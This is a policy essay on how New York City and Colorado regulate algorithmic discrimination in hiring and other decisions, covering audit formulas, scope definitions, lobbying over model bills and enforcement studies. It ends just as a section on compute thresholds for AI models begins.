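In American law, a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group has a disparate impact, even if nobody intends the harm. The Supreme Court recognised this in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high-school diploma and aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. In a case today, workers must first show that a practice excludes a group at a higher rate. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. The workers can still win if they point to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

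In 2016 Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst asked how well disparate impact doctrine would apply to programs that learn from past data. A company must decide what a good employee is before it can train a program to find one. If it chooses people who stay a long time, a group with higher turnover will score worse, however well its members work. The data may also contain the prejudices of earlier managers, which the program will learn. Barocas and Selbst were pessimistic about the law's second step, where an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts something relevant to the job, because these programs are designed to make such predictions.

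Audits offered a way to detect bias from outside. Since the 1960s and 1970s, civil rights investigators had sent actors of different races to ask about the same flat, and economists later sent out matching CVs under different names. Researchers adapted the method to software, and by 2020 the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, among others, wanted the law to require audits of automated hiring. But there was no agreement on what an audit should include. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or near the field and found that outsiders could hardly verify a claim that a product had been audited.

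In 2019, Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues warned that computer scientists who test a program for fairness tend to examine only the program, although the fairness of a decision also depends on the people and institutions around it. They called this mistake the framing trap. They also described the portability trap, which is the assumption that a tool that is fair in one setting will be fair in another.

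### The impact ratio

The statute, reprinted with its rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), requires an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests for disparate impact, but it contains no formula. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency that enforces the law, supplied one in a rule of April 2023:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

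Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 of the men and 27 of the women to the interview stage. The men's selection rate is 60 ÷ 200 = 0.30 and the women's is 27 ÷ 150 = 0.18. The impact ratio for women is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60, and for men it is 1.00. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity and for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex.

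Federal agencies have used the same arithmetic since 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, though this is only a rule of thumb and courts also look at other measures. The women in the example would need 36 interviews instead of 27 to reach 0.80. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60, keep using the software and still comply with it, although a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination laws.

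Some software gives each applicant a score and leaves the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools the rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. (The agency's first draft, in September 2022, would have compared average scores, and a vendor could have improved that ratio by adding 100 points to everyone's score.) Few employers interview the top half of applicants, so the audit can miss a disparity at the actual cut-off. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of their scoring rates is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of those are men, the ratio of selection rates is 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 0.25, but the published audit would still show 1.00.

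### What the number leaves out

The original bill, introduced in early 2020, would have required audits to cover every characteristic protected by the city's human rights law, including age, disability, caregiver status and sexual orientation, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), a law firm's note to clients. The enacted law requires tests only for race, ethnicity and sex, the categories on a federal form that large employers already fill in. It does not require tests for age discrimination, though Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal suit alleging that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

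Disability is a harder case, because scholars themselves doubted that an audit could measure it. In *Testimony of Manish Raghavan* (2020), Raghavan told the City Council that auditors can test only for characteristics on which somebody holds data, and that applicants may not want to disclose a disability or their sexual orientation. In *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), a letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a coalition of 20 groups argued that statistics cannot capture the range of disabilities. The groups wanted vendors to have to explain how they design for the bias that an audit misses, and applicants to be able to switch to another kind of test. These objections were a good reason to keep disability out of the ratio, but a much weaker reason to drop it from the audit and put nothing in its place.

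The ratio also doesn't show whether the software can tell good applicants from bad ones. A program that picked people at random would score close to 1.00 in a large enough sample. Stoyanovich (2020), a computer scientist at New York University, asked the Council in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* to make auditors report whether a tool works and whether the features it uses are relevant to the job. She described software that predicts performance from body language in a video as "at best an elaborate random number generator". Raghavan wanted auditors to test for differential validity, which exists when a tool judges one group more accurately than another. A program might pass 30 per cent of white and 30 per cent of Black applicants, but choose the strongest white applicants and a roughly random set of Black ones. Its impact ratio would be perfect, but the strongest Black applicants would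 often be rejected.

A selection rate counts only applicants, so it leaves out people who never saw the job advertisement. Software also affects who sees advertisements. Stoyanovich cited an experiment in which Google showed advertisements for a coaching service for highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times to simulated male users and 318 times to otherwise identical female ones. The city's rule defines a candidate as somebody who has applied for a specific position, so the audit does not cover recruitment advertising.

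The rules also fail to reflect the warning about setting. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules do not settle whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An employer may also rely on an audit of pooled data from several employers if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. A shop and a bank can then publish the same ratio for software that they use on different people with different cut-offs, so the rules permit the portability trap. Practitioners who carry out these audits have complained, in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), that a purely mathematical view of bias is insufficient.

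The audit covers only one of the three steps in a disparate impact case, the unequal rates. It does not examine whether the needs of the job justify the tool, which is where Barocas and Selbst expected the doctrine to fail, or whether a fairer alternative exists.

### "Substantially assist or replace"

The scope definition changed more often than anything else in the law. The 2020 bill covered any system "governed by statistical theory" that automatically filtered candidates to establish a preferred one, and it placed the main duty on the seller. Eleven civil rights, labour and research groups, among them the AI Now Institute and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, thought this definition too narrow. In BetaNYC's *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), a joint letter written two days before the Council's November 2020 hearing, they proposed covering any software, system or process that aims to "automate, aid,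 or replace human decision-making" relevant to employment. They also objected that an audit before sale could not establish compliance, since disparate impact depends on the applicants for a particular job, and said they could not support the bill as it stood. Stoyanovich spoke "in strong support" of the bill at about the same time, so the Council heard conflicting views from experts. By April 2021 a group of labour and civil society organisations had given up on audits, and in S.T.O.P.'s *Intro 1894-2020* (2021) they asked for a complete moratorium on the software.

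The version that the Council passed on 10 November 2021 moved the duty from sellers to employers. It covered tools whose output an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That phrase is close to the one the eleven groups had offered, but it adds "substantially". The Council voted under a message of necessity, a certificate from the mayor that lets members skip the usual week's notice of a bill's final wording. The mayor then let the bill become law without signing it. The statute contains no findings, so it does not explain why the list of protected characteristics was shortened or why "substantially" was added.

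The agency had to give that word a meaning. Its draft of September 2022 recognised three situations:

1. The employer relies on the software's output alone.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a recruiter.

The final rule kept the first two tests and cut "or modify" from the third. If a recruiter ranks an applicant third and the software's score pushes her down to ninth, the software has modified the recruiter's conclusion but may not have overruled it. The weighting test is even easier to avoid. An employer who gives the software 40 per cent of the decision, and an interview and work history 30 per cent each, needs an audit, but would not need one if the weights were 30, 35 and 35. An equal split between the software and an interview does not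 require an audit either, because the software does not count for more than the interview.

The agency said it revised the definition of the tools in December 2022 because it wanted the definition to be "focused". It did not explain why a tool with less than the largest share of influence on a decision should be exempt from an audit. After a second round of comments, it widened the definition of machine learning and related techniques by dropping a condition about how developers refine their models. Its notices record comments from employers, employment agencies, law firms, developers and advocacy organisations, but do not link any request to a change. The best evidence of such links is *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on an analysis of the public comments and interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. A later paper by researchers at the American Civil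 Liberties Union and several universities summarises its findings as showing that industry lobbying shaped both the definition of the tools and the restriction of audits to race and sex.

The advocates and scholars got some of what they wanted, and on the auditor's independence the rulemaking strengthened the law.

| Request to the Council | Who made it | Outcome in the law and final rule |
|---|---|---|
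| An auditor from outside the company | BetaNYC and allies | Granted; the rule also excludes anyone with a financial interest in the employer or vendor |
| Notice before the software assesses an applicant | CDT and allies | Granted, ten business days ahead |
| No loss of other legal rights | BetaNYC and allies | Granted |
| A different test for those who ask | CDT and allies | Applicants may ask; employers need not provide one |
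| Tests of validity or job relevance | Raghavan, Stoyanovich | Refused |
| Liability for selling or using a biased tool | BetaNYC and allies | Refused |
| A right for applicants to sue under this law | BetaNYC and allies | Refused |

The requests in the upper rows concern procedure, while those at the bottom would have attached consequences to bias or made auditors examine the tool's quality. The Council was entitled to refuse them, and the groups had put their case to it in public. The agency's reading of "substantially" is harder to excuse as a political compromise, because it decided whether most of the law would operate, and the only recorded reason for it is one adjective. Lobbyists in several states later fought over similar phrases, such as "controlling factor", in bills on algorithmic discrimination.

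### What researchers and auditors found

The law took effect on 5 July 2023. That autumn, for *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

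Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law. An employer with no visible report may not use such software, or may have concluded that its software does not "substantially assist" anyone. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the report somewhere obscure, or be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, and the law gives no one a way to challenge an employer's own judgment about whether it applies. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' inquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

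Employers have a financial incentive not to publish poor audit results. The fine can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a full year of violations, but a published ratio below 0.80 could help a plaintiff in a discrimination suit that costs far more. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the Cornell team collected were that low. This suggests publication bias, although the researchers say their data cannot prove it.

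Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) published a larger collection in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours finding every report published up to November 2024, which gave them 44 reports covering 116 audits, from about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80, always for a racial category or a combination of race and sex. This is less at odds with the Cornell figure than it looks, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53 per cent.

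Some of the reports were nearly worthless. The rule allows auditors to use test data if an employer has too few real applicants, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, and the city keeps no archive.

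Missing data did the most damage. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much that could matter. If *x* applicants are missing, the true selection rate of a group lies between

selected ÷ (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

because at one extreme all the missing people belong to the group and failed, and at the other they all belong to it and passed. Return to the 150 women, 27 of whom the software selected, and add 50 applicants of unknown sex. The women's rate could be as low as 27 ÷ 200 = 0.135 or as high as 77 ÷ 200 = 0.385. Against the men's 0.30, the ratio could be anything from 0.45 to 1.28. On this assumption 70 per cent of the ratios that the researchers could check might really be below 0.80. They concede that the assumption is unlikely,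 and when they spread the missing people in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent.

The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had published audits, so the review did not cover employers that had published none. Enforcement depends mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right agency. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was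 told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement, though their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

### The case for a first step

In testimony in 2020, Raghavan called the bill "a step in the right direction" and listed most of the weaknesses that later studies confirmed. An audit "cannot certify that a tool is free of bias", he wrote, but a duty to report may push vendors to improve. On this view, a legislature should begin with what auditors can calculate and add to it when the profession has better methods. Employers and their lawyers already knew the four-fifths arithmetic, and the law created paid work for independent auditors in a field that had little of it.

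Wright and colleagues are among the law's sharper critics, but they also credit it with some first steps. They expect it to do the most good inside companies, by making employers measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. One employer told them that it uses such tools elsewhere but has given them up for jobs in New York. Without the audits published under the law, Gerchick and colleagues would have had no random scores or missing applicants to report. Such numbers became more useful in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise disparate impact cases, although private plaintiffs can still bring them.

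People may mistake a weak first step for a strong one. When the law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove that their software was free of racial and gender bias. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured this, in a report that did not give the number of applicants in each group. A misleading claim like this may be worse for job seekers than no audit.

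Whether New York takes a second step depends partly on money. In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency accepted ten of 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it cited limited resources, said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and declined to investigate employers that had drawn no complaints. More inspectors would not end null compliance, because an employer can still weight its software at 30 per cent and fall outside the law. Wright and colleagues would define the tools by their purpose, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants counts, however the employer claims to use the result. That is close to the definition that the eleven groups sent to the Council in November 2020.

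## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law and the competing model bills

New York City's law covers only hiring and promotion, and an employer can avoid it by giving the software's score slightly less weight. From 2023, legislators in several states tried to write broader laws on algorithmic discrimination that would also cover loans, housing, insurance and medical care. Like the New York agency, they had to decide how much a program must contribute to a decision before the law applies. This time, outside organisations offered them complete model bills, which defined the problem differently.

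Colorado enacted the first of these broad laws in May 2024. Two years later, before any company had to comply, the state replaced it with a law that requires companies to notify people about automated decisions but no longer requires them to guard against discrimination.

### Three model bills

Civil rights lawyers defined the problem as unequal results. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023) would forbid companies to sell or use software that discriminates by race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic, including through disparate impact. Before releasing a product, a company would have to check whether harm is plausible and, if so, hire an independent auditor to examine how the software works and whom it might harm. Companies that use the software ("deployers" in bills of this kind) would reassess it every year, report to the Federal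 Trade Commission (FTC) and publish summaries. People could sue, and in some circumstances they could ask for a human to decide instead. The bill would also require software to work as intended and advertised, which partly provides the test that Stoyanovich asked New York's Council for but did not get. A summary of the bill links to research on software in hiring, health care and student lending, so its academic sources are easy to trace.

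Workday, which sells personnel software to more than half of the Fortune 500, thought the danger lay in machines that make decisions without people. In March 2024, The Record's investigation *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* described a confidential draft bill from the company that had circulated among state lawmakers. Under the draft, companies would assess the impact of their own tools, without independent audits, and workers would have no right to sue. Workday had a good deal at stake, since Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, had sued it after he was rejected for more than 100 jobs he had applied for through its software. Workday said the suit had no merit.

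The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, regarded regulation as the main problem. The preamble to ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, finalised in August 2024, describes governments' "panicked and misguided responses" to earlier technologies. The act would create an office to list the state rules that impede AI, and to propose new rules only where existing law cannot deal with concrete harm. Companies in a "Learning Laboratory" could receive relief from some rules, such as lower fines, for up to 12 months, with one possible extension. On discrimination, the act only supports enforcing existing laws, whether or not a company used AI. The preamble also warns against regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve special interests, yet the act lets officials negotiate relief with individual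 companies.

### "Controlling factor"

The most disputed words in the Workday draft are in its scope definition. According to The Record, the draft covers only tools specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to be the "controlling factor" in an important decision. The reporter found nearly the same wording in bills from at least six states: California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

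Suppose a hotel receives 400 applications for four front-desk jobs. Software scores each applicant. A recruiter reads the 40 highest-scoring applications, interviews ten people and hires four. The software ranks one woman 55th, so the hotel rejects her without anyone reading her application.

The hotel can say that a recruiter made the decision and that the score only set the order in which the recruiter read the applications. The vendor can point to a brochure that describes the product as an aid to recruiters. If both are right, the law does not apply, so neither company has to assess the tool and the hotel need not tell the woman about it. She could argue that the score alone controlled her rejection, and a judge might agree, but she doesn't know about the score, and the bills would not have let her sue. A hotel that asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank the applicants could avoid the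 law even if no human looked at any of them, because nobody had developed and marketed the chatbot for hiring.

Vendors usually sell hiring software as help for recruiters, so the phrase could exempt most of it. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that the phrase created "a loophole that swallows the entire law". New York's experience supports him, because most employers that answered the Cornell researchers had decided for themselves that the law there didn't apply to them.

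Workday has a serious argument for distinguishing tools that replace human decisions from tools that inform them. In a policy paper, Workday (2023) wrote that the first kind carries more risk because it makes decisions faster, in greater numbers and without human judgment. An informed person who uses a score can correct it and must answer for the result. The company also told The Record that impact assessments were a "tried and tested tool" and that public authorities would oversee compliance. Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* that Workday opposes private lawsuits because it thinks judges without technical expertise would interpret the law inconsistently.

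The argument works for a recruiter who reads every application and treats the score as one more opinion, but not for the hotel, whose recruiter used no judgment on 360 of the 400 applicants. A law could distinguish the two cases by whether a person reviewed the evidence before rejecting the applicant. The phrase "controlling factor" instead lets the hotel rely on its own description of its procedure.

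The phrase "a controlling factor" may not have originated with Workday, despite the label "Workday bill." The California Legislature's 2023 bill, *AB-331 Automated decision tools*, already covered tools that make a decision or are "a controlling factor" in making it. Workday's paper of June 2023 praised the bill as a promising benchmark for this reason. The company may have suggested the wording to California, or it may have found it in the bill and spread it. The Lawyers' Committee also lists AB 331 among its sources, so the bill is linked to two rival templates.

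Some sponsors were open about their dealings with Workday. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology firms. He had also spoken to a California legislator, because he thought legislatures should work together to avoid conflicting rules. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release for her 2024 bill quoted a Workday lobbyist saying the company was pleased to have contributed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2930* (2024), called the same bill "author-sponsored", meaning that no outside group was its formal sponsor. Workday endorsed the bill after the right to sue was removed, according to Bedayn and colleagues.

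James Maroney, the Connecticut senator behind that state's bill, told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after receiving its draft. He rejected the charge of promoting industry-written bills, pointing out that the Consumer Technology Association had paid for advertisements against the legislation. However, Bedayn and colleagues found that the industry as a whole offered tentative support while resisting the parts that would hold companies to account. None of the six bills became law that year.

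### What matching sentences can and cannot prove

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2025), Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) measured how far the three templates had spread. They collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 in Congress and the rest in the states and Washington, D.C.

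A program split the bills and the templates into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and compared the rest in pairs. It scored each pair based on how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into the other. The researchers called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80 per cent or more against the bill's text.

| Template | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where |
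|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York, Washington |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | California, Illinois, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Washington |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4 per cent, closely matched any template, though many of the others dealt with subjects such as deepfakes, for which none of the three templates would be much use. The researchers suggest that bad publicity may partly explain why Workday's count fell from five to one. The drop could also be chance, particularly since the 2025 data cover less than four months.

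The clearest match is a bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024 (S.5152). It follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but omits the whole part on data security. The ACLU, which published the study, was not neutral between the templates. It had endorsed the bill, as it disclosed in the study, and one of its lawyers had criticised Workday's draft in The Record. However, the matching was mechanical, and anyone with the texts could repeat it. Senator Ed Markey and several House members reintroduced the bill in December 2025, as GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) reported.

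Matching text can't show who copied whom, as Pham and colleagues concede about Workday's template. Three of the similar bills date from 2023, but nobody outside the company knows when it began to share its draft, so the bills may have influenced the template. The same doubt applies to the civil rights template, though they don't raise it there. The Lawyers' Committee published that template in December 2023, so the four similar bills from that year were probably its sources rather than copies of it.

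Similarly worded provisions can also set different rules. "A deployer shall perform an impact assessment of each tool every year" imposes a duty. Changing "shall" to "may" removes that duty, yet the two sentences are more than 90 per cent alike. The method would also miss a legislator who took only a scope definition, because one sentence is far short of the ten it requires.

This helps explain why other counts are higher. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), from the Communications Workers of America union, lists "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states, based on a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology. Colorado is on the union's list, but Pham and colleagues found no matching bill there. Connecticut's bill, which The Record had linked to Workday, also fell below their threshold. Colorado's law resembled the Workday draft in leaving assessments to the companies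 and denying people a new right to sue, but it took the opposite approach to which tools it covered.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Maroney had convened a working group of legislators from many states, as he had done earlier for data privacy, where other states copied Connecticut's law. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, worked on AI bills with Maroney and with Republicans from Alaska and Texas. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank with corporate and charitable funders, facilitated the group's discussions. *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, the Forum's published advice to state lawmakers, warned that very broad definitions would capture systems that are "not truly of concern". A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group on 1 March 2024. It is hard to establish from outside how much the Forum or Workday contributed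 to particular clauses, though a facilitator that favours narrow definitions can influence a bill without proposing any text.

*Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) moved quickly through the Colorado General Assembly, with Senate amendments on 2 and 3 May and House amendments on 7 and 8 May. It covered any AI system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a decision about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. A substantial factor was one that helped to make the decision and could alter the outcome.

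The law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care, an old standard in accident law meaning the precautions a sensible person would take, to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme that took account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also had to complete an impact assessment. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the assessment would cover the system's uses, data, limitations and foreseeable risks of discrimination, and how the company would monitor it. A company that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

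The law would have presumed that companies that did all this had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. It thus treated paperwork as a proxy for care, much as the EU's AI Act treats certification as a proxy for trustworthiness.

This text kept the scholars' central point that discrimination need not be intentional. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so a company could not defend itself by saying it meant no harm. The remedies were weaker than those in the Lawyers' Committee's bill, because deployers assessed themselves and only the attorney general could enforce the law. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, opposed the bill because it left so much to the companies. Sorelle Friedler, who studies AI bias at Haverford College, told the Associated Press that suing is how Americans generally assert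 their rights. The sponsors presented the bill as a first step, and Shelley Hughes, the Alaskan Republican in the group, said that such legislation was "not in stone".

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations on 17 May 2024 and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. In a letter to them that day, he criticised its "complex compliance regime". He also objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, saying that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct. His account of American law is doubtful because it leaves out disparate impact. His objection also rejected the premise on which the argument about biased software depends, that results can be discriminatory without intent.

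### Two delays, an executive order and a lawsuit

The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular 2025 session, and Polis called a special session that August. Industry criticism stalled the new proposals too, and Rodriguez settled for delaying the law until 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a work group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

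On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on national AI policy that criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination and singled out Colorado's. Trump claimed in the order that Colorado's law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The National Law Review reported that the order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them, and asked the FTC to explain when federal law overrides them. These measures put pressure on states, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A binding override would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

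xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in April 2026, claiming that the 2024 law violated the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side. The equal-protection argument has two obvious targets in the statute. One is the word "impact", because a company that must avoid unequal results by race may have to look at race when it adjusts its software. The other is an exception that let companies use AI to widen a pool of applicants for the sake of diversity or to redress past discrimination. On this argument, a law against discrimination makes companies treat people according to race.

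Colorado had a plausible answer. The definition covered only *unlawful* differences in treatment or impact, so it arguably prohibited no result that other laws allowed. Employers have also compared selection rates by race for decades without violating the Constitution. But some conservative Supreme Court justices have doubted whether disparate impact rules are compatible with equal protection, so the state could not be sure of winning.

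The attorney general and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement of Colorado's law. The judge agreed on 27 April without deciding whether the law was constitutional, and the legislature replaced it before the court ruled on that question. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the suspension extended to any replacement enacted in the same session, and xAI could ask for a new injunction against the replacement.

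### Disclosure in place of care

Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. Both chambers had passed it by large majorities, and Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, sponsored this one too. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | AI that makes a decision or is a "substantial factor" in it | Automated tools that use personal data and "materially influence" a decision |
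| Fields covered | Eight | Seven; legal services dropped |
| Duty concerning discrimination | Reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks | None of its own; existing discrimination laws apply |
| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, data, limits, and how it tested for discrimination | Uses, data, limits and instructions |
| Risk-management programme | Required | None |
| Impact assessment | Required | None |
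| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required; a prominent link or posted notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, an appeal with human review if feasible | The tool's role within 30 days; correction of data; human review as far as "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

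The scope definition, which lobbyists had fought hard over, survived fairly well. A tool "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The hotel's software would still be covered, and the new definition also reaches older scoring programs that might not count as AI. But the new version dropped most of what the law had required covered companies to do.

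The new law gives some useful rights to the woman whom the hotel's software ranked 55th. The hotel must tell her that software played a part in her rejection, and she can ask for the name of the tool and the kinds of data it used. If the tool recorded the wrong dates for her last job, she can have them corrected, though the hotel need not correct her score. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who looks at the evidence and "does not default to the system output". That wording addresses the weakness in Workday's human-in-the-loop defence rather well, because it describes what the reviewer has to do. But the review happens only after the rejection, only if she requests it, and only if the hotel can reasonably afford it.

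The kind of discrimination that scholars worried about can't be seen in a single application. Suppose 200 men and 200 women applied, and the software put 30 men and 10 women on the recruiter's list. The selection rates are 15 per cent and 5 per cent, an impact ratio of 0.33. Each of the 190 women who missed the list can receive an accurate notice about her own application without learning any of these figures, and the law does not require the hotel to calculate them. The 2024 law would at least have required someone at the hotel to consider the risk in advance.

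Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act, which never depended on the 2024 law. The new statute makes that act easier to use in some ways. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable for discriminatory decisions, prevents companies from blaming the software, and voids contracts that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to its business partner. Someone who learns that software rejected her may now suspect discrimination, and if she sues, her lawyers can demand the selection rates. Disclosure can therefore help enforce the ban, if people read the notices and find lawyers.

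It does not replace the duty to look for discrimination before it happens. It may even leave companies with a reason not to look, since a hotel that has never calculated its selection rates has no record of any disparity. Connecticut took a different approach in 2026 with a law that, according to Arnold & Porter, prevents employers from using automation as an excuse and lets courts count anti-bias testing in an employer's favour. Texas moved further from the scholars' argument by requiring proof of intent.

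The loss in Colorado was also smaller than it may appear from the table. The companies would have done the 2024 assessments themselves, mostly out of public view, and unions had thought them too weak to support. But the assessments, the duty of care and the risk programmes aimed to prevent harm, while the new law mostly helps people after a decision has gone against them. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, lists the duty of care, the risk programmes, the assessments and the reports among the protections that the legislature removed. It adds that many of the industries likely to use such tools are exempt. Health-care providers, for instance, are exempt from most of the rules except as employers.

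If the test is whether lawmakers weighed the argument openly, this was a compromise, not a distortion. The legislature explicitly repealed the duty after negotiations that included consumer advocates, and the new statute is not presented as a way to prevent algorithmic discrimination. But the legislature was negotiating under pressure from a lawsuit that the federal government supported. Federal pressure may have decided the outcome, or it may have hastened a change the governor had wanted since 2024. (EPIC notes that Polis also supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws.) It is unclear from the votes which explanation is right.

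The result draws on all the templates, but its treatment of discrimination is closest to ALEC's, which relied on existing law from the beginning. ALEC's toolkit (2026) also includes a separate model act on the same principle, the Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act. Colorado's legislators may have reached this position without copying ALEC, because once legislators give up a special duty for AI, only existing law remains. A program that compares sentences would not detect the resemblance.

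In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the FTC said that the new version raised "many of the same concerns" and that federal law might override it. The agency objected that liability pressures developers to alter what their models produce. Since that liability comes from Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws, the objection would apply well beyond the 2024 statute.

The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming that enforcement would take two-fifths of one full-time employee. The attorney general must adopt rules on the notices and the human reviews by 1 January 2027, and may clarify what "materially influence" means. He has less room to interpret that phrase than New York's agency had with "substantially", because the statute already lists ranking and scoring as examples.

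## Computing power as a legal threshold for dangerous models

The New York City and Colorado laws cover software based on its role in decisions about people. That approach doesn't suit a general-purpose model such as the ones behind ChatGPT, because the company that trains it cannot know who will use it or for what. Lawmakers who fear that somebody will use a model to make a pathogen or break into a power grid need another way to choose which models to examine, preferably before release. Several have chosen the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

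### The argument for counting operations

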